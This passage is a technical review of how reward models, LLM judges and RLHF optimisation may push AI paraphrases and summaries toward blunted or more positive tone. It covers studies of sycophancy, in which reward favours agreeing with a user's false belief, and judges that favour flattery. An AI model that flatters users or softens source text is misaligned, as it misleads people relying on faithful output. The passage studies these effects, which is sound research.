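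Length may add to the gap. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that preference labels correlate with length. VADER also scores a long pleasant answer higher than a short one with the same tone.

Votes on Chatbot Arena avoid the pooling problem because users compare two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They then calculated how often answers with one tone beat answers with another.

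| Winning tone | Losing tone | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 0.58 points of reward. That lead would be substantial if it came from tone alone, but better answers are often warmer too. Refusals, for example, are usually colder and less useful than proper replies, and newer models may be both more capable and more expressive. Arena fitted a regression that estimates the effect of tone along with each model's strength, and positive sentiment still had a strong positive effect. The regression can't separate tone from quality among answers by the same model, which Arena lists as a possible confounder in its post.

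Very negative answers do surprisingly well. Arena suggests that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where users want a rude answer and vote for the chatbot that gives one. Raters who judge tone by what the request calls for might also prefer a harsh paraphrase of a harsh complaint.

Preference data such as the InstructGPT comparisons contain too little rewriting to settle whether raters and reward models favour positive wording in paraphrases and summaries. Raters can check a paraphrase of a complaint against the original, but they have no reason to mark down a pasta recipe for being cheerful. A reward model trained mostly on recipes and similar answers could still give higher scores to cheerful paraphrases.

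### One-word answers

Researchers can test a reward model directly by having it score text that no rater ever judged. Christian and colleagues did this with ten open reward models that had 2 to 27 billion parameters and ranked highly on the RewardBench leaderboard. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

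The reward models scored words quite differently. One small Gemma-based model gave very high scores to "love" and "wonder", while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. But scores generally rose with the positivity of the word, as rated in standard word lists. Any good reward model should show this pattern when the question is what the greatest thing is.

In eight of the ten reward models, reward rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. If changing "good" to "wonderful" added one point to the reward, for example, and changing "horrible" to "mediocre" added only 0.3, a language model trained on that reward would gain more by strengthening praise than by softening criticism.

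When Christian and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best", nine of the ten models showed the same asymmetry. When they asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. On average, the asymmetry also reversed, so that differences among negative words mattered more, but only five of the ten models showed this. They suggest that the usual practice of asking raters which answer is better, never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among negative words.

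A request to paraphrase a complaint falls between these prompts. The instruction is neutral, but the source is negative, so words such as "damp" and "ignored" belong in a good paraphrase. If a reward model scores words as it did for the question about the worst thing, it will favour these negative words, which would preserve the tone or even encourage harsher wording. If it scores them as it did for the question about the greatest thing, it will favour more positive words. Half the models did not show the reversal, so different reward models could push paraphrases in different directions.

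Neither response would produce blunting, because neither gives a reason to weaken praise. Two other findings fit blunting slightly better:

- Some noncommittal answers and refusals, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both the "best" and the "worst" prompts.
- Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for sentiment, this still held for eight of the ten models on the "worst" prompt, though for only two on the "best" prompt.

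Strong language often uses rarer words. A reward model that favours common words could therefore reward replacing "squalid" with "not very clean" and "sublime" with "very good", even if it has no preference for positive or negative wording. This is speculative, since a reward model may score a word differently in a full paraphrase than on its own.

Reward models can also have preferences that did not come from raters. Developers build each reward model from an existing language model, called its base model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base model tended to rank words more similarly, even after controlling for leaderboard rank. A reward model that favours pleasant words may have inherited some of that preference from its base model.

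### Judges that avoid emotional answers

Language models now do much of the judging for preference datasets, so their biases matter too. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested six of them on maths and science questions. Each question came with two answers, one clearer than the other, and GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The judges usually chose the clearer answer less often when it was the one rewritten, and tended to choose it more often when the other answer was rewritten. They therefore tended to disfavour all four tones, cheerful least and fearful most.

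Newer models behave similarly. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff repeated the test with 150 questions and included several models from 2026. An emotional rewrite changed the verdict of GPT-4o in 31% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 29% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 40%. When the researchers sent the original questions and answers a second time, each of these models changed at most 2% of its verdicts.

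A judge that prefers less emotional wording would encourage blunting, because it might favour a calmer paraphrase over a faithful one for both a furious complaint and a rapturous review. If it also penalises angry wording more than cheerful wording, complaints would move further toward neutral than praise would. The Warwick researchers reported both blunting and this larger shift in negative text for tweets about climate change.

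The match may be a coincidence, because an angry tone is out of place in a maths answer but appropriate in a paraphrase of an angry review. Lukassen and colleagues also note that the rewrites may have made the answers less clear, so the judges could have been right to reject some of them. Their study did not test reward models. On Chatbot Arena, neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, so human voters in open conversation seem to prefer different tones from AI judges marking maths.

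### Rewriting an answer twice

A researcher needs two answers that differ only in tone to test whether a reward model favours positive wording. A language model asked to make an answer more positive will often also correct typos and improve the grammar, so any of these changes could explain a higher reward.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this problem by rewriting each answer twice. For an answer that starts out negative, the method works like this:

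1. A language model rewrites the answer to be positive and is told to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the result to be negative again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites.
4. The researcher subtracts the negative rewrite's score from the positive rewrite's score.

For an answer that starts out positive, the rewrites go in the opposite order. The average difference over many answers is the estimated effect of tone. Both texts being compared are rewrites, so the typo corrections should cancel.

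In one of the paper's tests, the researchers added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then measured how much the first letter affected a reward model's scores. It should make no difference. One review with typos scored -7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to -5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a consonant adds two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at -5.6, so the correct estimate for that review is zero.

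The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting, and that the reward for those side effects adds to the reward for tone without interacting with it.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to film reviews and to assistant conversations from a dataset called HH-RLHF. The estimated effect of sentiment on reward was larger than a simple comparison of positive and negative answers had suggested. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the simple comparison gave the larger estimates. The sentiment results appear only in charts, but the paper also prints ten randomly chosen answers from HH-RLHF with their scores. The positive rewrite scored higher than the negative one in eight cases, the same in one and lower in one. Four of the ten are shown here:

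| Positive wording | Negative wording | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouillabaisse is "a wonderful example" of a seafood soup | It is "a disappointing example" | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| It's "great" to try relaxation techniques | It's "frustrating" to try them | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Potatoes and other vegetables are "exciting options" | They are "unpopular choices" | 0.107 | 0.090 |
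| "Enjoying" about one cigarette a day | "Suffering from" about one a day | 0.049 | 0.052 |

Some of the negative rewrites are worse answers. One wrongly describes potatoes as unpopular, and another tells a person who asked for advice on relaxing that it is frustrating, which doesn't help them. The largest gap of the ten came from an answer about what a criminal justice degree can do, which the rewriter turned into a list of what it cannot do. Rewriting twice removes side-effects that occur in both directions, but not a factual error that appears only in the negative version. So the reward model may have favoured accuracy and usefulness in some of these cases and positive wording in others.

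Another limitation is that the film reviews have no source text to match. If the prompt only asks for a film review, calling the film the best ever made is as acceptable as calling it the worst, so a preference for the positive version is a matter of taste. In a paraphrase of a negative review, changing "worst" to "best" would be a serious error. The sentiment results suggest that reward models often favour positive text when there is no source to contradict it, but they do not show whether reward models still favour it when there is one.

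### Tracing a bias to the training data

If a reward model favours positive wording, the preference might come from its training data, its base model, or how it generalised from the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues investigated this for five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. Their method could also work for positive wording.

The study used pairs of answers, made by rewriting twice, in which one version had more of a feature than the other. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Averaged over the features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three judges in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time.

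All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, so the researchers examined 2,500 of its comparisons. Raters chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the comparisons where only one answer used a list, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of those where only one used jargon. Under a Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of 0.64 and 0.18 points.

The researchers then measured how strongly each feature correlated with people's and reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was -0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly disliked the features when little else differed between the answers, while the reward model favoured them. A reward model can therefore learn a stronger preference than its raters have, perhaps because it uses jargon as a sign of expertise that was present in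 the original answers.

Flattery was a partial exception. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. Language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Datasets that rely on such judges could therefore contain a stronger preference for flattery than those that rely on people.

To apply the method to valence, a researcher would first find comparisons in the training data where one answer was clearly more positive than the other, and count how often raters chose the more positive one. Counting rewriting prompts separately would show whether raters favour positive answers as often for those prompts as for others. The researcher would then compare the choices of people and reward models on new pairs that differ mainly in tone. If people preferred the faithful paraphrases and the reward model preferred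 the more positive ones, the raters' views on paraphrasing would not explain the reward model's preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on corrected pairs, which is one possible remedy.

### A test on paraphrases

None of the studies above gave a reward model a negative text together with faithful and brightened paraphrases of it. The experiment would be simple. For each complaint, the reward model would score a faithful, a softened and a cheerful version, first as answers to a request for a paraphrase and then as answers to a request for a new hotel review. The scores below are invented:

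| Answer | "Paraphrase this complaint" | "Write a hotel review" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Softened | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cheerful | -1.0 | 0.9 |

Only differences within a column are meaningful. When there is no source, this reward model favours positive wording, scoring the cheerful version 0.7 points above the faithful one (right-hand column). When the texts are judged as paraphrases, the cheerful version scores two points below the faithful one. The softened version scores only 0.2 points below, which corresponds to winning 45% of comparisons with the faithful version. A reward model like this would prevent obvious reversals of the guest's verdict but do little to prevent softening. If the softened version were slightly ahead of the faithful one, further training could enlarge its lead.

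The experiment should also include glowing reviews, to distinguish a preference for milder wording from a preference for more positive wording. People should judge the same pairs with the source in front of them, so that their preferences can be compared with a reward model's.

Two recent methods come close to this design. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to neutralise surface features, including tone, and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. It doesn't separate tone from features such as formatting and wordiness. It also uses only the absolute size of the change, so a reward model that favoured cheerful answers and one that favoured gloomy answers could get the same result.

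*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another, then tests each explanation by editing the answers. Adding the feature cited in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved. It is easy to believe that a paraphrase scored higher because it was more cheerful, but that explanation needs the same check, which would mean making a faithful paraphrase more cheerful and restoring the complaints to a cheerful one.

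Rewriting twice would help isolate tone, but it could not replace the faithful version. If the first rewrite leaves out the cold shower, the second cannot restore it, so the comparison would measure the reward for tone but not the reward for keeping the guest's facts.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues spent only about $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice. Faithful paraphrases may be harder to get. If they came from a language model that softens what it rewrites, they would already be too mild, and the reward model would be scoring one softened version against another. People would need to write the faithful versions, or at least check them against the originals.

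## How optimisation can turn a small preference into a change of tone

A reward model may score a softened rewrite only slightly above a faithful one, but training on that reward can make softening the usual response. The size of the effect depends on the reward gap divided by β, the weight of the KL penalty. If β is 0.05, a gap of 0.2 points gives a ratio of 4.

### The best model for a given reward

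RLHF looks for the model π that maximises E[r(x, y)] - β KL(π ‖ π_ref). For any prompt x, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other model does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

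DPO starts from this same relation. Putting it into the objective gives, for any model π,

E[r(x, y)] - β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) - β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the maximum. In practice, training only approximates π*, because a language model has limited capacity and training stops after a finite number of steps.

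Suppose the reference model can produce three rewrites of a hotel complaint, with these invented valences, rewards and probabilities:

| Rewrite | Valence | Reward | Reference model | Trained, β = 0.2 | Trained, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | -0.8 | 1.0 | 60% | 38.0% | 3.4% |
| Softened | -0.3 | 1.2 | 30% | 51.6% | 92.4% |
| Cheerful | +0.2 | 1.1 | 10% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Mean valence | | | -0.55 | -0.44 | -0.30 |

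Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the softened version over the faithful one 55% of the time, so they are close to indifferent. But training multiplies the odds of softened against faithful by exp(0.2 / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. This factor is 2.7 when β is 0.2 and 55 when β is 0.05. If the model was equally likely to write either version before training, it would write the faithful one only about 2% of the time with the weaker penalty.

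Nearly all of the rise in valence comes from softening. The cheerful rewrite scores higher than the faithful one but lower than the softened one, so strong optimisation makes it rarer. A researcher who counted only reversed verdicts would conclude that training had improved the rewrites.

### Valence follows its covariance with reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for shifts of this kind. Take 1/β as the strength of optimisation. As it increases, the mean of any feature of the answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that feature and the reward, calculated over the answers that the model currently gives. For valence v:

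d E[v] / d(1/β) = Cov(v, r)

The covariance is positive when rewrites that are more positive in tone tend to have above-average rewards. For the reference model in the table, it is 0.0225. Multiplying it by 1/β = 5 gives a predicted rise of 0.11, which matches the change from -0.55 to -0.44. At 1/β = 20, the predicted rise is 0.45, but the actual rise is 0.25 because the covariance shrinks as the model has fewer faithful rewrites left to replace.

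Optimisation can shift tone even if raters do not prefer mild wording. If softened rewrites also tend to be more fluent or better organised, a reward for fluency will covary with valence and make the tone more positive. The reference model's outputs must also vary in tone. If it always paraphrased complaints with the same tone as the source, the covariance would be zero and optimisation would have nothing to amplify.

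The rule covers blunting as well as an upward shift. A glowing review might have three possible rewrites with valences of +0.8, +0.3 and -0.2, and the same probabilities and rewards as before. The reward is again higher for milder wording, so the mean valence falls from +0.55 to +0.44 and then to +0.30. The gap between complaint and praise narrows from 1.10 to 0.59, while the average of the two stays at zero. An upward shift would need a reward that is higher for more positive wording with both kinds of source. The evidence on reward models does not show which of these rewards is more common when the output must match a source text.

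### The same mechanism in sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed the rule to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user's prompt expresses or implies. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief. Training changes that share by

p(1 - p)(m_agree - m_correct) / Z

where m_agree is the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing answers and m_correct is the average over those that correct the user. When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends simply on which group has the higher average reward.

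Raters can create that difference in reward only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that raters will choose the agreeing answer, then average these logarithms. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the fit is only approximate, a positive average still guarantees a positive gap if the average is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on those pairs.

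Raters can prefer softened rewrites in most comparisons even when the average log-odds of choosing them are negative. Suppose that 90% of softened rewrites keep every fact and beat the faithful version 60% of the time, while the other 10% lose an important fact and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the softened version in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are -0.09. Very weak optimisation would make softening slightly less common. With β at 0.2, however, softened rewrites would go from 30% of the output to about 75%, because the model could avoid those that lose a fact and produce more of those that keep every fact. Shapira and colleagues note that the direction can flip as optimisation gets stronger, because the highest-scoring answers in each group then matter most.

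They also measured the gap in public reward models. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, they had a fine-tuned model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This kind of selection would also change the tone of the hotel rewrites without further training. If a service sampled four rewrites from the reference model in the table and kept the best-scoring one, it would return the softened version 76%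 of the time, and the mean valence would be -0.31.

The mathematics applies to softening as well as agreement, but the 30% to 40% figure applies only to agreement. Estimating a corresponding figure for tone would require reward scores for faithful and softened paraphrases of the same texts.

### Summaries lose emotional range

The theory predicts a change of tone when the reward covaries with valence. Two papers from Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional report what happened in trained summarisers. The multilingual study by Krasitskii and colleagues compared the sentiment of sources and summaries. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for the SFT model before preference training.

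The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They started with SFT and then applied PPO or DPO with different values of β. A classifier scored the sentiment of the summaries, and ROUGE-L measured their overlap with reference summaries.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 0.210 | | 35.8 |
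| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | -12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | -42% | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | -65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | -20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | -28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | -33% | 36.7 |

The abstract gives the loss under RLHF as 30% to 40%, but the PPO results range from 12% to 65%. Using variance also makes the change look larger than it is on the original scale. When variance falls from 0.210 to 0.121, a drop of 42%, the standard deviation falls by 24%.

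Three human annotators also noticed the difference. Across 50 pairs of summaries, they gave the SFT model's summaries an average score of 3.4 and the RLHF model's 2.1, where lower scores mean more neutral. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.62. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that the difference is purely a classifier error.

Neither paper reports the average valence before and after training, and a fall in variance cannot show the direction of a shift. Annotators did rate the summaries as more neutral, which suggests blunting. The results are evidence of a narrower range of tone, with no sign of added optimism.

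The multilingual study found that sentiment varied less in summaries than in their sources in all eight languages tested. Variance fell by 25% in English and 38% in Hungarian, and the results for Arabic and Finnish were close to Hungarian's. The researchers suggest that languages with many word forms express sentiment through rarer words, which training suppresses more. But a translation model produced the non-English texts, and the study has no SFT results for these comparisons, so translation and ordinary summarising may explain part of the pattern.

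*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* also describes suppression as strongest in Finnish and Hungarian, but in its table the RLHF summaries have a variance of 0.163 in Finnish, 0.175 in Hungarian and 0.121 in English. The description could still be right if the SFT summaries in Finnish and Hungarian varied much more, or if the table lists the variance lost instead of the variance left. The same doubt applies to a table comparing types of summary, where summaries in the model's own words have a variance of 0.208 and summaries that copy sentences have 0.142, although the text describes the first group as losing more sentiment.

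### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is the main cause. They argue that it suppresses uncommon words, including many emotional ones, and that neutral wording is a low-risk way to earn reward.

The formula for the best model gives a reason to doubt this. If every answer had the same reward, π* would equal π_ref, and emotional words would be exactly as common as in the SFT model. A result in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how the penalty achieves this. It splits the penalty into two parts:

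-KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)]

H is entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. The first part rewards this variety, and the second discourages wording that is rare under the reference model, as Krasitskii and colleagues suggest. The two balance exactly when the trained model's probabilities match the reference model's. If the SFT model uses an angry phrase in one summary out of 20, the penalty alone does not push the trained model to use it less often.

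The argument about risk has a similar problem, because the objective uses average reward and has no term for its spread. Suppose neutral wording always gets a reward of 1.0, while emotional wording gets 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half. If the reference model uses each kind of wording equally often and β is 0.2, the best model uses emotional wording 61% of the time, since it can favour the cases that get 1.2. Disagreement among raters doesn't create a penalty for risk either, because a reward model turns their mixed judgements into one score for each answer.

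The larger problem is that, on measures of both variance and ROUGE-L, the models behave as though a larger β meant more optimisation. A larger β should keep the model closer to the SFT model, so variance should approach 0.210. Instead, as β rises, variance falls to 0.073 under PPO and 0.141 under DPO, and ROUGE-L moves further from the SFT model's 35.8. In the multilingual study, variance under PPO falls from 0.58 to 0.44 over the same range of β.

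### What the attribution scores measure

Krasitskii and colleagues support their explanation with a method they call Policy Attribution. It divides the training loss into the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. The calculation moves in 50 steps along a straight line from the SFT model's parameters to the trained model's. At each step, it measures how each part of the loss responds to the log-probability of a particular word, and it then combines the responses. The researchers interpret a negative score for the penalty as suppression of that word. To save computing time, they analysed only the 10% of words with the strongest sentiment.

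*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* states that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words. The table behind this figure gives each component's positive and negative shares:

| Part of the loss | Negative share | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 82% | 18% |
| Clipping | 75% | 25% |
| Reward | 58% | 42% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so 82% is the share of the penalty's own attribution that was negative, not the penalty's share of the total suppression. If the penalty had 10 units of attribution and the reward had 100, the penalty would account for 8.2 units of suppression and the reward for 58.

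In the multilingual study, the penalty accounts for 62% of the suppression, the reward for 28% and clipping for 10%. These shares add up to 100%, so they can be used to compare the components. The 82% and the 62% can both be correct because they measure different things, but only the 62% supports calling the penalty the largest contributor.

Even the 62% may not mean that the penalty made summaries flatter than the SFT model's. The multilingual study reports these average scores:

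| Component | Positive words | Neutral words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.42 | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| KL penalty | -0.31 | -0.12 | -0.34 |
| Clipping | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Here the reward promotes emotional words and the KL penalty restrains them. The penalty should do this when a word has become more common than it was in the SFT model, pulling it back toward its old frequency but not below it. The measured emotional range decreased, whereas scores like these would make sense if preference training had increased the range and the penalty had limited the increase.

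*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* writes the KL part of the loss as log(π / π_ref). The derivative of this expression with respect to a word's own log-probability is 1, whether the word is "furious" or "table", so the method as written could not single out emotional words. The researchers' code may calculate something different, and the toolkit they promise to release would show whether it does.

### Possible explanations for the reversed trend

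Other studies support the usual view that a KL penalty preserves variety. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained summarisers with PPO on the same collection of Reddit posts. With Gemma-2B, the share of distinct word sequences among ten summaries of a post fell from 0.40 after SFT to 0.21 after PPO. Raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.075 restored some variety but lowered the reward.

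*SuperHF* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a related training method. Without a penalty, the model's answers became very alike, while a strong penalty kept them about as varied as the base model's. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that maximising average reward pushes a model towards fewer kinds of answer, and that the penalty opposes this.

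These studies measured variety of wording or outcome, which can change separately from emotional range. A model could write ten nearly identical summaries of an angry post and ten nearly identical summaries of a happy one, and still preserve the difference in tone. The studies make the trend found by Krasitskii and colleagues surprising but do not refute it.

One possible explanation is where the training program applies the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two placements of the same log-ratio. Subtracting it from the reward, as the original RLHF recipe does, pushes the model toward the reference on average. Adding it directly to the loss has no average effect, because each update lowers the probability of whatever words the model has just generated, and these changes cancel out over many samples. The penalty then behaves like β = 0 plus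 random noise that grows with β.

In experiments on mathematics problems, several runs with the penalty in the loss became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs without a penalty. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* also writes the penalty as part of the loss, though this may only be loose notation, since standard PPO puts it in the reward.

Sampling settings could cause a different fault. Both papers used TRL, a Hugging Face software library. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the estimated KL can become negative if the training program does not sample purely from the model's probabilities, for instance if it considers only the most likely next words. A negative penalty gives the model a bonus for moving away from the reference, and a larger β increases that bonus. The multilingual study lists restricted sampling among its training settings but does not specify whether the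 restriction applied during training or only when the finished models wrote their summaries.

Neither fault would explain the DPO results, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers and has no separate KL term. A reversed β label would explain the results of both methods. Some researchers, including Shapira and colleagues, use β for the strength of optimisation, so a larger value means a weaker penalty. If the tables followed that convention, all six trained models would fit the theory. But in both papers' equations, β is the weight of the penalty, and there is no other evidence of a mix-up.

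The theory also allows a real reversal over a limited range. A larger β must bring the best model closer to the reference in KL divergence, but a single statistic can still move away from its reference value and then return. Mild optimisation might remove emotional wording, and stronger optimisation might restore some of it by favouring a different kind of answer. If so, variance should start rising again at β well above 0.2.

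A model can also lose tonal range while staying close to the reference model. If the SFT model writes an angry summary one time in ten, a model that never writes one but otherwise keeps the same proportions has a KL divergence from it of only 0.105. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.021 points of reward, so a slight preference for calm summaries could outweigh it.

*ARMOR* (2026) found a related asymmetry in models trained on reasoning tasks. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), but KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is large when a model stops giving answers that the reference gives, fell much more slowly. This could explain why a strong penalty fails to protect emotional range, but not why a stronger penalty removes more of it.

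The loss of range relative to the SFT model is better supported than its explanation. The loss appears under both training methods and at every β tested, and the human ratings also show it. The explanation is less certain because a reward model's slight preference for calm wording could produce the same loss without the penalty.

### What a replication should report

A replication could separate these explanations with a few extra runs and more detailed results:

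- Results at β = 0 and at a very large β. If summaries lose as much range at β = 0, the penalty cannot be the cause. At a very large β, variance should return to the SFT model's value, and if it does not, something is probably wrong with the training program.
- The KL divergence and reward that each model reached. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) examines the trade-off between the two for summarisers across a range of penalties. The nominal β can be misleading. As Lambert explains in his course slides, Ziegler and colleagues set a target for KL and let a controller adjust β during training, so the first value need not resemble the last.
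- The exact formula for the penalty, whether it enters the reward or the loss, and the sampling settings during training.
- The average valence, intercept and slope for the SFT and preference-trained models on the same sources, with separate results for negative, neutral and positive texts. These would distinguish blunting from an upward shift.
- One definition of sentiment variance. The multilingual study defines it as the spread within a text, and *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* as the spread across the dataset, yet both give 0.121 for the RLHF model. The multilingual study also gives 0.51 at β = 0.10 in another table.
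- The spread between repeated training runs. The multilingual study used three random seeds, but its tables give only single values, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between neighbouring values of β is chance.
- The total attribution for each part of the loss, for neutral words as well as emotional ones. A penalty that lowers every word's score equally has no particular effect on tone.

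## Is preference training the cause? Tuned models compared with untuned ones

The suspicion about preference training dates to at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues compared their RLHF models with plain language models, which had only learned to predict text. The models completed sentences about people of different races and religions. The RLHF models' sentences were much more positive, whichever group they described.

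### Finishing a sentence

Each prompt asked for help completing a sentence that began, for example, "The Atheist man was very". A sentiment classifier then scored the completed sentence. The models had no source text to preserve, so a positive ending was no less accurate than a negative one.

Bai and colleagues skipped the usual SFT stage, so their comparison isolates preference training better than most. But besides choosing helpful replies, their raters tried to provoke harmful ones, including toxic language. They marked the worse of two replies, and training then discouraged replies like it. A model that has learned not to insult religious groups will score higher on this test even if it has no general tendency toward cheerful wording.

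Training could also raise average sentiment by making the model's output less varied. Bai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning narrows a model's output, and that the gender biases of large RLHF models closely resemble those of plain models at a lower temperature, which favours the most probable words. Sentiment could narrow in the same way. For example, a plain model might finish a sentence positively (+0.5) 60% of the time and negatively (-0.5) 40% of the time, for an average of +0.1. If training makes it give the more common kind of ending 90% of the time, the average rises to +0.4, even if no rater preferred positive endings.

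The classifier also made mistakes. Bai and colleagues questioned its near-zero score for a completion about an atheist who was critical of religious dogma and drew his ethics from reason and observation.

### Fifty rewrites in a row

Perez and colleagues gave 20 human texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments) to six tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Mistral AI's models. Depending on the task, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. The model then repeated the task on its own output until it had produced a chain of 50 texts. They ran every combination of text, model and task five times, which produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

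To find where a chain would end up, the researchers fitted a line with intercept a and slope b from the human original's valence, V_0, to the last text's. They then treated the last text as the start of another 50 steps on the same line. After k rounds of 50 steps, the valence is

V = p + b^k (V_0 - p)

Here p is the line's fixed point, a / (1 - b). Every round multiplies the distance from p by b, so the valence converges on p if b is between -1 and 1.

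The convergence point, a / (1 - b), is hard to estimate when rewriting changes little, because 1 - b is then close to zero. If a is 0.02, the point is 0.2 with a slope (b) of 0.90 but 0.4 with a slope of 0.95. The slope is therefore more informative than the convergence point for faithful rephrasing.

The range of valence scores changed little over 50 rephrasings and more in the freer tasks. The table gives 95% credible intervals for the differences between those tasks and rephrasing. Strength is 1 - b, averaged over the text's valence, toxicity, difficulty and length.

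| Task | Strength of the pull, against rephrasing | Convergence point for valence, against rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| New text inspired by the original | 0.04 to 0.24 stronger | 0.11 to 0.47 higher |
| Continuation | 0.22 to 0.42 stronger | 0.09 to 0.45 higher |

One starting text is an angry message calling a former friend an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 continuations by GPT-3.5, it became a tribute to a dead friend whose laughter would be a beacon of hope. After 50 rounds of inspiration, it was an essay on the joy of authentic relationships. The rephrased version dropped the word "blow-hard" but still ended the friendship and accused the reader of arrogance and insincerity.

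To test whether the freedom to change a text was responsible, Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom produced a stronger pull for every property except length.

A long chain of rephrasings is a sensitive test for a steady upward shift in valence. If each rephrasing raised valence by 0.01 and nothing offset the increases, 50 of them would raise it by 0.5. The results count against such a drift. They are weaker evidence about a change that happens entirely in the first rewrite, because the statistical tests compared later texts with that rewrite, not the human original. The blunting that the Warwick researchers found in single rewrites could therefore coexist with stable scores later in a chain.

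### Base and instruct versions in the same chains

Perez and colleagues also ran the chains with base and instruct versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B. An instruct version is a base model after SFT and, in many cases, preference training. The instruct versions converged on shorter and more difficult text, but the researchers saw no marked difference in positivity.

This counts against a large effect of preference training on these two models. If SFT or preference training had made their wording much more cheerful, the convergence point should have moved, unless the other stage cancelled out the change.

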